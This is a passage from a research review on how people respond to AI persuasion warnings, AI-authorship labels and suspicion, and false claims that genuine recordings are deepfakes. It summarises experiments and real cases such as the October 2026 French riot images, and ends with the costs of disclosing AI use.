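| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI favours the other party, stronger version | 30 | 28% (16 to 40) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI favours the other party, milder version | 30 | 23% (9 to 35) |
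| Costello and colleagues | AI's goal announced | 10.9 | 16% (−23 to 56) |
| Costello and colleagues | Introduced as a debate | 10.9 | −6% (−45 to 33) |

The losses are largest for contested policies, smaller for economics, and smallest for conspiracy theories, which fits the idea that factual beliefs are less sensitive to warnings. But the subject may not be the cause, because the notices also differ from row to row, and telling people that an AI has a party bias is not the same as telling them that it wants to persuade them.

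Strength of evidence could also matter. Costello and colleagues' chatbot lost most of its effect without facts, which suggests that people were responding to the evidence and had less need to judge its source. However, the British campaign chatbot also relied on facts, and disclosing its intent still halved its effect. The effect of disclosure may depend on how much the evidence proves. There are good arguments for almost any seriously debated policy, even an unwise one, so someone who learns that a chatbot was told to present one side can reasonably assume that it left out the other and discount its facts. But a specific answer to a specific doubt can make sense no matter who gives it. For example, a person who thinks the Apollo flag was waving in the wind can learn that a horizontal rod held it out.

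Warnings don't seem to need to mention an instruction to conceal to make an AI much less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the rest of the card, but Orchinik and Rand's warnings cut persuasion by about half without mentioning concealment. Secrecy may have turned people against the campaign more than against its arguments.

Costello and colleagues' announcement may also have been too reassuring. Both it and the announcement of a debate were single sentences in a paragraph that still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". All the notices that clearly reduced persuasion gave people a reason to think the AI was biased, secretive or on the other side. Ballot and colleagues' results also suggest that neutrality matters. People may not mind an AI trying to change their minds if they think it is being fair. An experiment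 could test this by announcing the AI's goal with and without the assurance of neutrality. The announcement should also be harder to miss, as it was for the British participants, who had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds and saw the message repeated in a banner throughout the chat.

The headline results may also conflict less than they seem to. Only 132 people read the announcement of the AI's goal, and Costello and colleagues calculate that their comparisons had a 61 to 75% chance of detecting a halved effect, while researchers usually aim for at least 80%. They estimate that the announcement reduced the effect by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. Halving the standard effect would mean a reduction of 5.4 points, which is just inside that interval. Their estimate amounts to a 16% loss, compared with 48% in Orchinik and Rand's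 study. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The debate group makes chance a less convincing explanation, because those people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Averaging the two groups gives a loss of about 0.6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3.4 points either way, which rules out a halving of the effect. But being invited to a debate may feel fairer than being the target of persuasion, so the two groups may not be comparable. Announcing the goal may well weaken this kind of debunking, but probably less than warnings weaken political persuasion.

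### What warnings do to accurate messages

None of these experiments shows a warning turning people away from the chatbot's position on average, though some individuals may have moved away from it. Drift is unlikely to explain all of the remaining effect. In the British experiment, people's initial support for their assigned policy averaged about 50 out of 100, so a general drift towards the middle would have barely changed the average. In the conspiracy experiment, the 9.1-point fall after the announcement was also much larger than the 1.4-point change among people who chatted about something else.

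The warnings reduced how much people learned from accurate messages. More than 95% of the British chatbot's factual claims passed the researchers' accuracy check, although people had some reason to discount its arguments because it gave only one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is a clearer case because ChatGPT defended the consensus among economists. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken view, 34.4% of those who saw no warning dropped it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. Those who saw that warning wrote and argued more rather than disengaging. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards.

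The two versions of the stronger warning used true statements and genuine photographs to present the same chatbot as an ally of opposite parties. Both Democrats and Republicans learned less after reading their version. The statements and photographs had no bearing on whether, say, tax cuts pay for themselves, so a true warning about a source can mislead people about the quality of its arguments.

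An even-handed caution seems to do less harm. Another of DiGiuseppe and Robison's groups read that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as the final word. Both partisan warnings weakened the corrections significantly more than this caution did. Given the size of the groups, this implies a best estimate that the caution removed at most about a tenth of the chatbot's effect. But the caution did not mention persuasion, and every participant talked to a truthful chatbot, so it may have done less harm only because it was too mild to have much effect on any message, true or false.

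No study yet shows whether a general warning about AI persuasion reduces the influence of misleading chatbots without also reducing that of accurate ones. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that they did not test factual beliefs or persuasion for socially useful ends. A proper test would show people the same warning before conversations with an accurate chatbot and a misleading one. A warning that halved the effect of both would not make people better at telling them apart. If the claims mattered equally, such a warning would do more good than harm only where people meet misleading chatbots more often than accurate ones.

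## How suspicion spreads to unlabelled and human-made messages

Labels and warnings make people think about AI, which may lead them to suspect unlabelled messages, including ones that people wrote. Readers rarely suspect ordinary text until something prompts them. But in one experiment, nearly half of the participants mistook a genuine news photograph for an AI image when a questionnaire raised the possibility. General warnings about AI can also make people doubt both true and false news.

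### When readers expect a mixture

In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed Americans ten short profiles of Airbnb hosts and asked them to rate how trustworthy each host seemed, from 0 to 100. Humans had written all the profiles, but some of the 389 participants in the first experiment were told that an AI system had written every one. Average trust was 66.64 whether participants thought the hosts or the AI had written the profiles.

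In the second experiment, about 200 people read that AI had written some of the profiles, without learning which. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. Each step on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated" was associated with a drop in trust of 2.5 points for hosts who generally seemed trustworthy and about 0.8 points for the others. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

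A third experiment, with 208 people, used new profiles. People in an earlier test had thought half of these profiles were AI-written and half were human-written. The averages in this table are calculated from the published regression.

| What participants believed | Trust in AI-like profiles | Trust in human-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote everything | 71.1 | 69.3 |
| A mixture, without labels | 70.3 | 71.5 |
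| A mixture, with labels | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| A mixture, and they had to guess the author first | 66.2 | 69.4 |

Participants rated AI-like profiles lower than human-like ones only when they expected a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles, and rated them lowest when they had to think about authorship before rating the host. Ratings for human-like profiles didn't fall, so suspicion didn't spread to the whole site. Without labels, the AI-like profiles scored only 0.9 points lower than when people thought hosts had written everything. Most of the change in the gap came from higher ratings for human-like profiles, though either shift on its own could be due to chance. Expecting a mixture may therefore shift trust from some writers to others more than it reduces trust overall.

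One possible reason is that using AI looks like a choice when only some hosts do it, but guests learn nothing about a particular host from it when every host uses the same system. Participants rarely questioned the accuracy of profiles they thought were AI-written, but they often found them inauthentic, and some thought the host must be lazy.

Later research also suggests that context affects trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI-altered video reduced trust most when it appeared alongside unaltered video. In the paper's own experiment, 214 people rated LinkedIn-style posts, some of them real posts from before 2020 and others AI rewrites of those posts. The researchers didn't mention AI beforehand, and participants trusted both kinds almost equally, with a difference of 0.016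 on a five-point scale.

When participants later had to say which posts involved AI, they chose posts rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than those rewritten by a smaller model, Gemma 3 (48.9% against 37.2%). Yet they had trusted the Claude versions more. Sounding like AI seems to do little to reduce trust in a post when readers aren't thinking about AI.

Even when people know that someone used AI, they may not trust that person less. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* found that telling people a picture was AI-generated lowered their ratings of its quality but, on average, did not make the person in it seem less trustworthy.

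### A real photograph taken for AI

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested suspicion of pictures. Its 2,870 participants, all British adults, read a real article on protests in California, published by The Conversation, a news site led by academics. The article came with either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line naming the picture's source. Participants chose whether to receive the outlet's newsletter, then had to say yes or no when asked if the picture was AI-generated.

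| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real, with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without labels, 47.2% of people called the real photograph AI-generated, and 45.8% said the same of the AI image. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, so people's impression that a picture was AI-generated was worthless as evidence of where it came from. Crediting the agency reduced mistaken suspicion by only about 4 percentage points, which could be chance. Some of the 47.2% were probably guessing, because the question had no "unsure" option. The question may also have made people think of AI, so fewer may have had doubts while they were reading.

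Demand for the newsletter barely differed between the four groups. But among people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 41.1% of those who thought it was real wanted the newsletter, compared with 31.3% of those who thought it was AI-generated. Those who thought it was AI-generated also rated the outlet's accuracy lower, at 3.0 out of 5 compared with 3.6. Suspicion of a picture may therefore damage the outlet that publishes it. But the researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, and people who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to think its pictures are fake.

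The similar averages don't rule out harm from suspicion. Even if suspicion lowered demand by 10 points among the readers who felt it, a credit that reduced the share of suspicious readers by 4 points would raise overall demand by only 0.4 points, too little for this experiment to detect. Adena and colleagues also estimated the effect of suspicion using only the differences in belief that the labels produced. By this method, suspicion lowered ratings of the outlet's quality, but the estimate of its effect on demand was too uncertain to show whether there was one. This is weak evidence of harm, because the labels changed few people's beliefs and may have affected the ratings in other ways.

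A few participants assumed that AI had written the article too, one of them because of the label on the picture. Suspicion spread here from an image to a text, but the researchers did not measure belief in what the article reported. Their results can't show whether doubts about a photograph weaken belief in a true report or turn it into disbelief.

### Who gets suspected

Some human writers seem to attract more suspicion than others. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman had people assess press releases from fictional freelancers, whose names and photographs suggested their gender, race or nationality. They found some evidence that participants suspected men of using AI more than women, and men with East Asian names more than men with names typical of white Americans. Participants who suspected AI use also rated the writing lower and were less willing to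 hire the freelancer, regardless of the freelancer's apparent group.

Suspicion of AI authorship may make writing seem poor, but poor writing may also cause the suspicion. In Dibia's study of Amazon reviews, reviewers who alleged AI authorship complained much more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation. Formulaic writing also attracts suspicion, even when the formula serves a purpose. All six critical reviews of computer security books that alleged AI authorship were about guides to certification exams, which follow the published list of exam topics. Official health notices are formulaic for similar reasons, so readers may be especially likely to suspect them.

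People sometimes suspect AI even in a live conversation with a human. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied 75,777 WhatsApp chats with a crisis helpline in India, where human counsellors worked without AI. Clients suspected AI in 0.8% of chats in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. Their doubts generally seem to have been sincere, unlike those of people who knowingly dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Common triggers were unanswered questions and repetitive or impersonal replies, which can happen when counsellors follow safety scripts or handle several chats at once. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many chats.

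Most counsellors answered these doubts with reassurance, after which 82% of clients became less suspicious or moved on. When counsellors returned to the client's problem instead, only 48% moved on. Reassurance may not explain the whole difference, since counsellors may have avoided the question more often in chats that were already going badly.

### How often people suspect AI without a prompt

People reading personal messages seem to give little thought to whether AI wrote them. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application to work as a nanny. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score with an overall average of zero.

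People who learned nothing about how Alex had written the email gave a score of 0.43, about the same as people who read that Alex had written every word (0.39). The score fell to −0.94 among people who read that AI had written it. Others read that it could be either, and their average was 0.13. If they weighted the two possibilities by how likely they thought each was, they put the chance of AI authorship at about 19%:

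(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

Zhu and Molnar think this shows too little suspicion, because 45.7% of the participants had used AI for messages to other people in the previous two weeks. But that is a share of people, not messages, and it includes people who only had AI edit what they had written. So a 19% chance that AI wrote an entire email may be roughly right.

Estimates of suspicion depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

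| Material | How researchers measured suspicion | Share suspecting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with human counsellors | Clients raised it themselves | 0.8% to 2.6% |
| Amazon bestsellers | Critical reviewers raised it themselves | 4.4% |
| Emails from "Alex" | Inferred from ratings after a reminder about AI | 19% |
| Human-written LinkedIn posts | Direct question, with an "unsure" option | 22% |
| Real news photograph, no credit | Direct question, yes or no only | 47% |

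The lowest figures leave out people who had doubts but didn't mention them, and the highest includes guesses. The materials also differ, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the questions. But in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, a reminder lowered ratings of the same emails without giving any evidence that AI had written them.

### Warnings that make people doubt true news

Public warnings about AI can also remind people that a message may be AI-written, including people who then read only genuine news. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* that ordinary measures against misinformation can lower belief in true information as well as false.

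In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made participants more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

A warning can also reduce trust in AI without protecting people from a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people, some of whom read a warning before a misleading AI-written article. The warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Debunking the article reduced its influence, and combining the warning with debunking eliminated it.

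Both results concern general warnings. Notices about a particular chatbot's aims did weaken its influence, but the people who received them were about to talk to that chatbot.

### Fake pictures, fake text and genuine pictures

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, combined 60 effects from 24 publications on AI-generated misinformation, with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, people in the more recent studies seem more likely to rate AI-generated text as accurate and more sceptical of visual misinformation than in earlier ones.

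Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two of the Panel's researchers, write in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that people now often find false AI-written text more believable than the truth. They consider the scepticism about pictures useful and attribute it to public awareness of crude fakes, such as images of hands with seven fingers. Part of the trend may instead be due to researchers showing people different fakes in different years.

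This scepticism is useful only if people still believe genuine pictures. People who look for visible mistakes, such as extra fingers, can learn to tell some fakes from real photographs, although this will help less as image generators make fewer such mistakes. People who doubt every striking picture will reject real ones too. The photograph experiment suggests that this broader doubt is common, because people suspected the real picture as often as the fake. But it tested only one scene at one time, so it can't show whether doubts about genuine photographs are growing.

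The trend for text is bad for efforts against misinformation. It is mildly reassuring for honest senders, because people who readily believe false AI-written text are unlikely to reject true text merely for sounding like AI.

Valenzuela and Herasimenka recommend explaining to people in advance that AI systems make mistakes and how they generate content. In the studies they reviewed, such explanations lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Whether this is worth doing also depends on how much the explanations lower belief in true information.

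### How common falsehoods must be for a warning to help

Suppose again that belief averages 70 out of 100 for true items and 40 for false ones. This time a warning lowers belief in true items by 8 points and in false items by 10, so discernment rises from 30 to 32.

Whether their beliefs are closer to the truth overall depends on p, the share of the items they meet that are false. The average movement towards the truth, in points per item, is

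10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

This is positive only if p is greater than 8/18, or about 44%.

| Share of items that are false | Average movement towards the truth |
|---|---|
| 5% | −7.1 |
| 20% | −4.4 |
| 50% | +1.0 |
| 80% | +6.4 |

Experiments often use equal numbers of true and false items, as Altay and Gilardi did with headlines. The warning would look helpful in such an experiment, with an average gain of 1 point per item, but it would do much more harm than good in a news feed where 5% of posts are false. In that feed, a warning that lowered belief in false posts by 10 points would do as much harm as good if it lowered belief in true posts by only about half a point.

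As with AI labels, a true post backfires only if it would otherwise have raised belief by less than the 8 points lost.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a point of belief in a falsehood did ten times as much harm as a point of doubt about a truth, the warning's benefits would equal its harms when about 7% of items were false. A warning with these effects could be worthwhile for unsolicited investment offers, where fraud is common and expensive, but do harm if a platform showed it above all news.

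## False claims that genuine evidence is AI-made

Public doubt about AI helps people who have something to hide. Someone caught on a recording can call it fake, and some of the audience will believe them or at least become unsure. In American experiments, politicians who falsely dismissed a true written report as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing. The tactic mostly failed against video, but a later German experiment suggests that people can also come to doubt genuine footage.

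### Why deepfakes help liars

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. The liar doesn't need a fake, whereas most of the dangers described in *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) come from fakes that people believe. Chesney and Citron expect the dividend to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because people who know that anyone can fake a video have a reason to doubt genuine ones. If so, the general warnings that make people doubt true news may also help liars. They add that deepfakes give people an excuse to reject evidence they don't like.

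Fallis's argument about deepfakes concerned how much viewers learn from a video. The philosopher Regina Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings also affect what people are willing to say. Recordings sometimes expose lies, as happened to Richard Nixon. He denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

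Rini thinks recordings matter even more when nobody plays them, because a witness who knows that somebody may have filmed an event has a reason to describe it honestly and carefully. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes appeared, but Rini argues that the hint made Comey more credible, because he would have been foolish to lie about the conversations if he thought tapes might exist.

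Rini fears that a series of public disputes over possible deepfakes will destroy this discipline. A recording would then count as just one more person's word, and people who lied about public events would have less to fear. One objection is that people doctored photographs long before Photoshop, and we still mostly trust one another. Rini replies that videos feel more real than photographs, so losing faith in them may be more of a shock. A second recording of the same event also used to strongly confirm the first, but a forger with the right software can produce that too.

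Rini admits that these predictions are speculative, and one of Rini's examples shows that denying a recording can fail. In 2018 a Japanese reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior finance official, of sexual harassment and released a recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon had to resign.

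### Experiments with false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether false denials work. They ran five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 Americans in total. Each participant learned about a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians no longer active: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. In two experiments, some participants watched the clip while others read a transcript. The other three used only text.

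Participants then saw either a reply that the researchers had written in the politician's name or no reply. One version of the reply was meant to create uncertainty. Williamson quotes its main line in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other version was meant to rally supporters by saying that opponents would say anything to hurt the politician. The table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician compared with no reply, in standard deviations.

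| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Rallying supporters | +0.15 | +0.21 | Not significant | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read only the transcript said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who also read either reply. Many of the people who softened became neutral rather than supportive. Among independents in the last experiment, the uncertainty reply raised the share who were neutral from 31% to 44%, but the share who would support the politician rose only from 16% to 21%.

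Schiff and colleagues expected replies that raise uncertainty to work best on independents, and replies that rally supporters by attacking opponents to work best on the politician's own party. The rallying reply did raise support most within the politician's party, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised support by 0.17 standard deviations among supporters of the other party. The uncertainty reply did not work especially well on independents. Either the two replies work in much the same way or the experiments can't separate them.

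It is also unclear how much the replies changed belief. Three experiments found no significant effect, but their question was whether "the story" was true, and some participants may have taken that to include the politician's side. In the fifth experiment, the question was whether the politician "really said" the words. Without a reply, 44% thought so, compared with 36% after the uncertainty reply and 35% after the rallying one. More people also chose the middle of the scale after a reply.

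That fall means that people discounted a true report. The experiments had no group that never saw the report, so they could not test for backfire directly. But backfire is very unlikely, because hardly anyone would believe that a politician had made a particular offensive remark without having heard about it.

Much of the benefit of these replies may come from denying the report at all, rather than from people's fear of fakes. In another experiment, the politician called the report misinformation, simply denied it, or apologised. Calling it misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, while a simple denial did not do significantly better than an apology. But the two kinds of denial differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance.

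### What a fact-check did

In one of the text experiments, some participants also read a fact-check, supposedly from a non-partisan organisation, which reported that there was evidence the politician had made the remark. The politician's false claim of misinformation raised support by 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check, but when participants also read the fact-check, support was 0.01 standard deviations lower than when the politician stayed silent.

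This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The dividend in that experiment was small and not quite significant even before the fact-check, so there was little to remove. Given the published standard error, the politician could still have kept a gain of up to about 0.08 after the fact-check. The researchers measured support, not belief, and showed the fact-check immediately after the lie, with no reply from the politician. A real politician would answer back, and many voters would never see the correction. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the advice about spotting fakes offered at the end.

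### Why video was harder to deny

People may believe video more readily because watching it resembles seeing the event. They may also think video is harder to fake than text, as it certainly was in 2021. But the politician's replies to the two formats also differed. The politician denied a story when responding to the transcript, but called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. Some of video's apparent protection against these denials may therefore come from how they were worded.

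Video was already not fully protected in 2022, when the rallying reply worked against it. The researchers suggest this could be because more people had heard of deepfakes (the share who had not dropped from 22% to 8% between the two experiments) or because the second experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling is strong. They also recruited participants for the second experiment through a different survey company.

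In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel suspected that the American result underestimated the danger. In early 2024, they showed a German sample of 182 people a genuine clip of an American politician slurring their words. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic legislator in Connecticut. Participants read that the politician was allegedly drunk, and then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake.

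| Average rating (1–7) | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Phelan's clip seems manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Comey's clip seems manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Leadership ratings were about one standard deviation higher after the false claim than after the apology, a very large difference for a single statement. But an apology for being drunk at work is also a confession, which probably lowers ratings by itself. Without a group that got no reply, the study cannot separate the benefit of the lie from the harm of the apology. Increased suspicion of the clip accounted for only about a sixth of the gap, which also suggests that the confession mattered.

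The ratings of the clips themselves are more informative about belief, but they have the same problem, because an apology confirms that a clip is real. After the deepfake claim, viewers were undecided on average about Comey's clip (a rating of about 4) and leaned towards thinking Phelan's was manipulated. Even people who had read Phelan's apology were roughly undecided about his clip. Slurred speech may be unusually easy to doubt, because anyone can make a speaker sound drunk by slowing down the recording.

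| | Schiff and colleagues, video only | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Who took part | 3,467 American adults | 182 people in a German sample, mostly students |
| What the clips showed | Offensive or embarrassing remarks | Slurred speech |
| Familiarity | Half the clips somewhat familiar | Politicians mostly unknown to viewers |
| Deepfake claim compared with | Silence | An apology |
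| Result | Gain in one of four comparisons | Large gain |

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to the later date alone. Grohmann and colleagues point out that people tend to believe what they have seen before, so familiar American clips may have been harder to deny. The German participants also had no stake in Texas or Connecticut and little reason to care who was lying.

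The German experiment shows that viewers can be unsure about genuine footage of strangers, but not that lying about footage works better than keeping quiet, so video may still offer protection. The best evidence that lying works better is still the rallying reply in 2022. Williamson cautions that the American experiments came before convincing fakes were widely available, and video generators have improved greatly since the German one. A denial is probably more plausible now, but measuring how much more would take a new experiment that includes a politician who stays silent.

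Neither study found that false claims did much to lower trust in the media. The decrease was not significant compared with silence in the American experiments, or compared with an apology in the German one. In the American experiment that included an apology, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the false claim than after the apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right.

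### Denials outside the laboratory

Politicians called genuine recordings fake before AI could plausibly have made them. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were authentic.

In August 2024 Donald Trump wrote that Kamala Harris, his opponent in the presidential election, had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her visit to Detroit's airport. Several news organisations had their own pictures and live video of the same crowd. In September 2025 Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already told journalists that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

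People could check both of these claims quickly, because there were other witnesses or an official who had confirmed the facts. It was much harder to check a late-2018 video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke months earlier and had not appeared in public since. Some opponents said the video was machine-generated, and some thought Bongo was dead and the military was hiding it. Rini considers a deepfake unlikely, since Bongo later reappeared, but reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. The doubters may have been sincere, in which case this isn't an example of the liar's dividend, but it still shows how much harm a mistaken suspicion can do when people have no other way to find out the truth.

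### The French riot pictures of October 2026

On 17 October 2026 France had some of its worst urban unrest in years, and fabricated pictures spread among the real ones. The Greek news site ENIKOS listed a Pink Panther, a half-naked elderly couple and Palestinian flags under the Eiffel Tower among the fakes in *Οι AI φωτογραφίες από τις διαδηλώσεις που έκαναν τον γύρο του κόσμου* (2026). One post about an alleged attack on the couple had more than 3 million views by 19 October, when the Paris prosecutor's office said it had no information to support the story, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). Turcev identified an aerial view of Paris in flames as another fake in *Cette image aérienne de Paris en feu a été créée par intelligence artificielle* (2026), written for the French fact-checking site Les Surligneurs.

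President Emmanuel Macron complained about such pictures in Doha on 21 October. *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* (Boero, 2026) takes its title from his phrase for them, "scenes that never happened", and reports that he also attacked Trump directly. According to *Krise in Frankreich* (Stuttgarter Zeitung, 2026), Macron saw no direct foreign interference in the riots themselves but accused certain circles of deliberately misrepresenting them. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that he did not say which images he meant.

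Macron was right that fakes were circulating, and there is no good reason to call his remarks a liar's dividend, which would require him to have dismissed a particular genuine recording as fake. But he didn't say which pictures were fake, so people couldn't use his warning to tell real ones from false ones. A viewer who hears only that some riot pictures are fake has a reason to doubt all of them a little, including genuine footage of violence. If the viewer is told instead that the aerial view of Paris in flames is fake, they can ignore that picture and have no new reason to doubt the rest. A government that wants people to believe its own footage next time should therefore name the fakes, as the fact-checkers did.

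Vague claims are also harder to disprove, because a journalist can check whether a specific clip is genuine but can't check a statement about images in general. An official who wanted to discredit real footage without risking an obvious lie could make the same kind of remark that Macron made about actual fakes, and listeners would have trouble telling the two remarks apart.

### What false denials do to true ones

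Sometimes a person who calls a video of themselves a deepfake is right. Schiff and colleagues suggest that such people may get no "truth-teller's dividend", because deepfake claims had little effect against video in their experiments. None of the experiments tested a true denial, but by Bayes' rule, a denial should become weaker evidence that a video is fake as false denials become more common.

Suppose viewers think that a share p of damaging clips are fake. Everyone who appears in a fake denies it, and a share d of those in genuine clips falsely deny theirs. After a denial, the chance that the clip is fake is

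p / [p + (1 − p)d]

| Share of guilty people who deny | Chance of a fake after a denial, if p is 20% | Chance of a fake after a denial, if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 91% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 22% | 53% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

When few guilty people lie, an honest denial raises the chance that the clip is fake from 20% to 71%. When nine out of ten guilty people lie, it raises the chance only to 22%. Viewers then give the true denial little weight, though they have no reason to treat it as a sign of guilt. Innocent people still do better to deny a fake than to stay silent, even when hardly anyone will believe them, because in this model only guilty people stay silent.

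Liars lose credibility too, since viewers can't tell their denials from honest ones. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that the tactic may stop working if politicians overuse it. But the spread of fakes makes false denials more believable. If half of all damaging clips are fake, viewers who hear a guilty person deny a genuine one will think it at least 50% likely to be fake, even if everyone denies every clip. An honest person gets the same benefit of the doubt but can no longer expect to be believed much more than a liar.

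A true denial can backfire if viewers think guilty people are more likely to issue denials than innocent ones. Many public figures ignore fakes to avoid drawing attention to them. Suppose half of the people in fakes deny them, while 90% of those in genuine clips do. If 20% of clips are fake, a denial lowers the chance that a clip is fake to 12%, whereas silence raises it to 56%. Whether audiences reason this way is an open question. An experiment could test this by showing viewers a deepfake, with a denial for some and silence for others.

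An honest speaker needs evidence that a liar would find hard to produce. Either can say "That isn't me", but it is harder for a liar to point to the original recording used to make the fake, name witnesses who were there, or supply a verifiable record of where a file came from. More footage from the speaker's own office may not help much, because Chesney and Citron expect some guilty people to fake evidence in their own defence. Confirmation from somebody with no interest in the outcome, like the reporters at the Detroit airport, is stronger evidence.

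## Whether to disclose AI use, and in what words

A health agency that used AI to draft an accurate post about raw chicken has to decide whether to tell readers. They will probably find the post slightly less credible if it does, but if it says nothing and the AI use comes out, readers may lose trust in the agency itself. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, call this the "dilemma of AI disclosure".

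### What disclosure and exposure cost

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who graded with AI by 16%, investors' trust in firms that disclosed AI use in advertisements by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%. Trust also fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector.

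"Backfire" in Ober's title means that people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less, not that anyone's beliefs became less accurate. A student can resent a professor for using AI to grade an essay and still accept the corrections.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann tested why disclosure lowers trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse where the managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 among those told he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT and 2.81 among the rest, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. The group told about ChatGPT also found him less typical, less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think AI use first strikes people as unusual, which makes them wonder whether the person is doing the job properly and means what he writes. If so, the penalty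 should shrink as AI use becomes normal, although in their earlier experiments even frequent AI users trusted people less after disclosure. The penalty may also be smaller for a notice about kitchen hygiene, because people don't expect an official to express personal feelings in one.

*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) found no significant loss of credibility in a news experiment with 997 people when the byline named AI from the start. When participants learned only later that the outlet had concealed its use of AI, they considered both the article and its source less credible.

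### When concealment pays

In Long and colleagues' experiment on the CDC's posts, disclosing AI use at the start lowered message credibility by 0.18 points but barely changed trust in the CDC, which fell by 0.01 points out of seven. Participants who learned only afterwards, supposedly from news reports, that the CDC had concealed its use of AI trusted it 0.51 points less.

Let p be the chance of discovery, and let w be the number of points of message credibility that the agency would give up to keep one point of trust. The expected costs are

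disclosing: 0.18 + 0.01w

concealing: 0.51pw

| Chance of discovery | Concealing, if w = 1 | Concealing, if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
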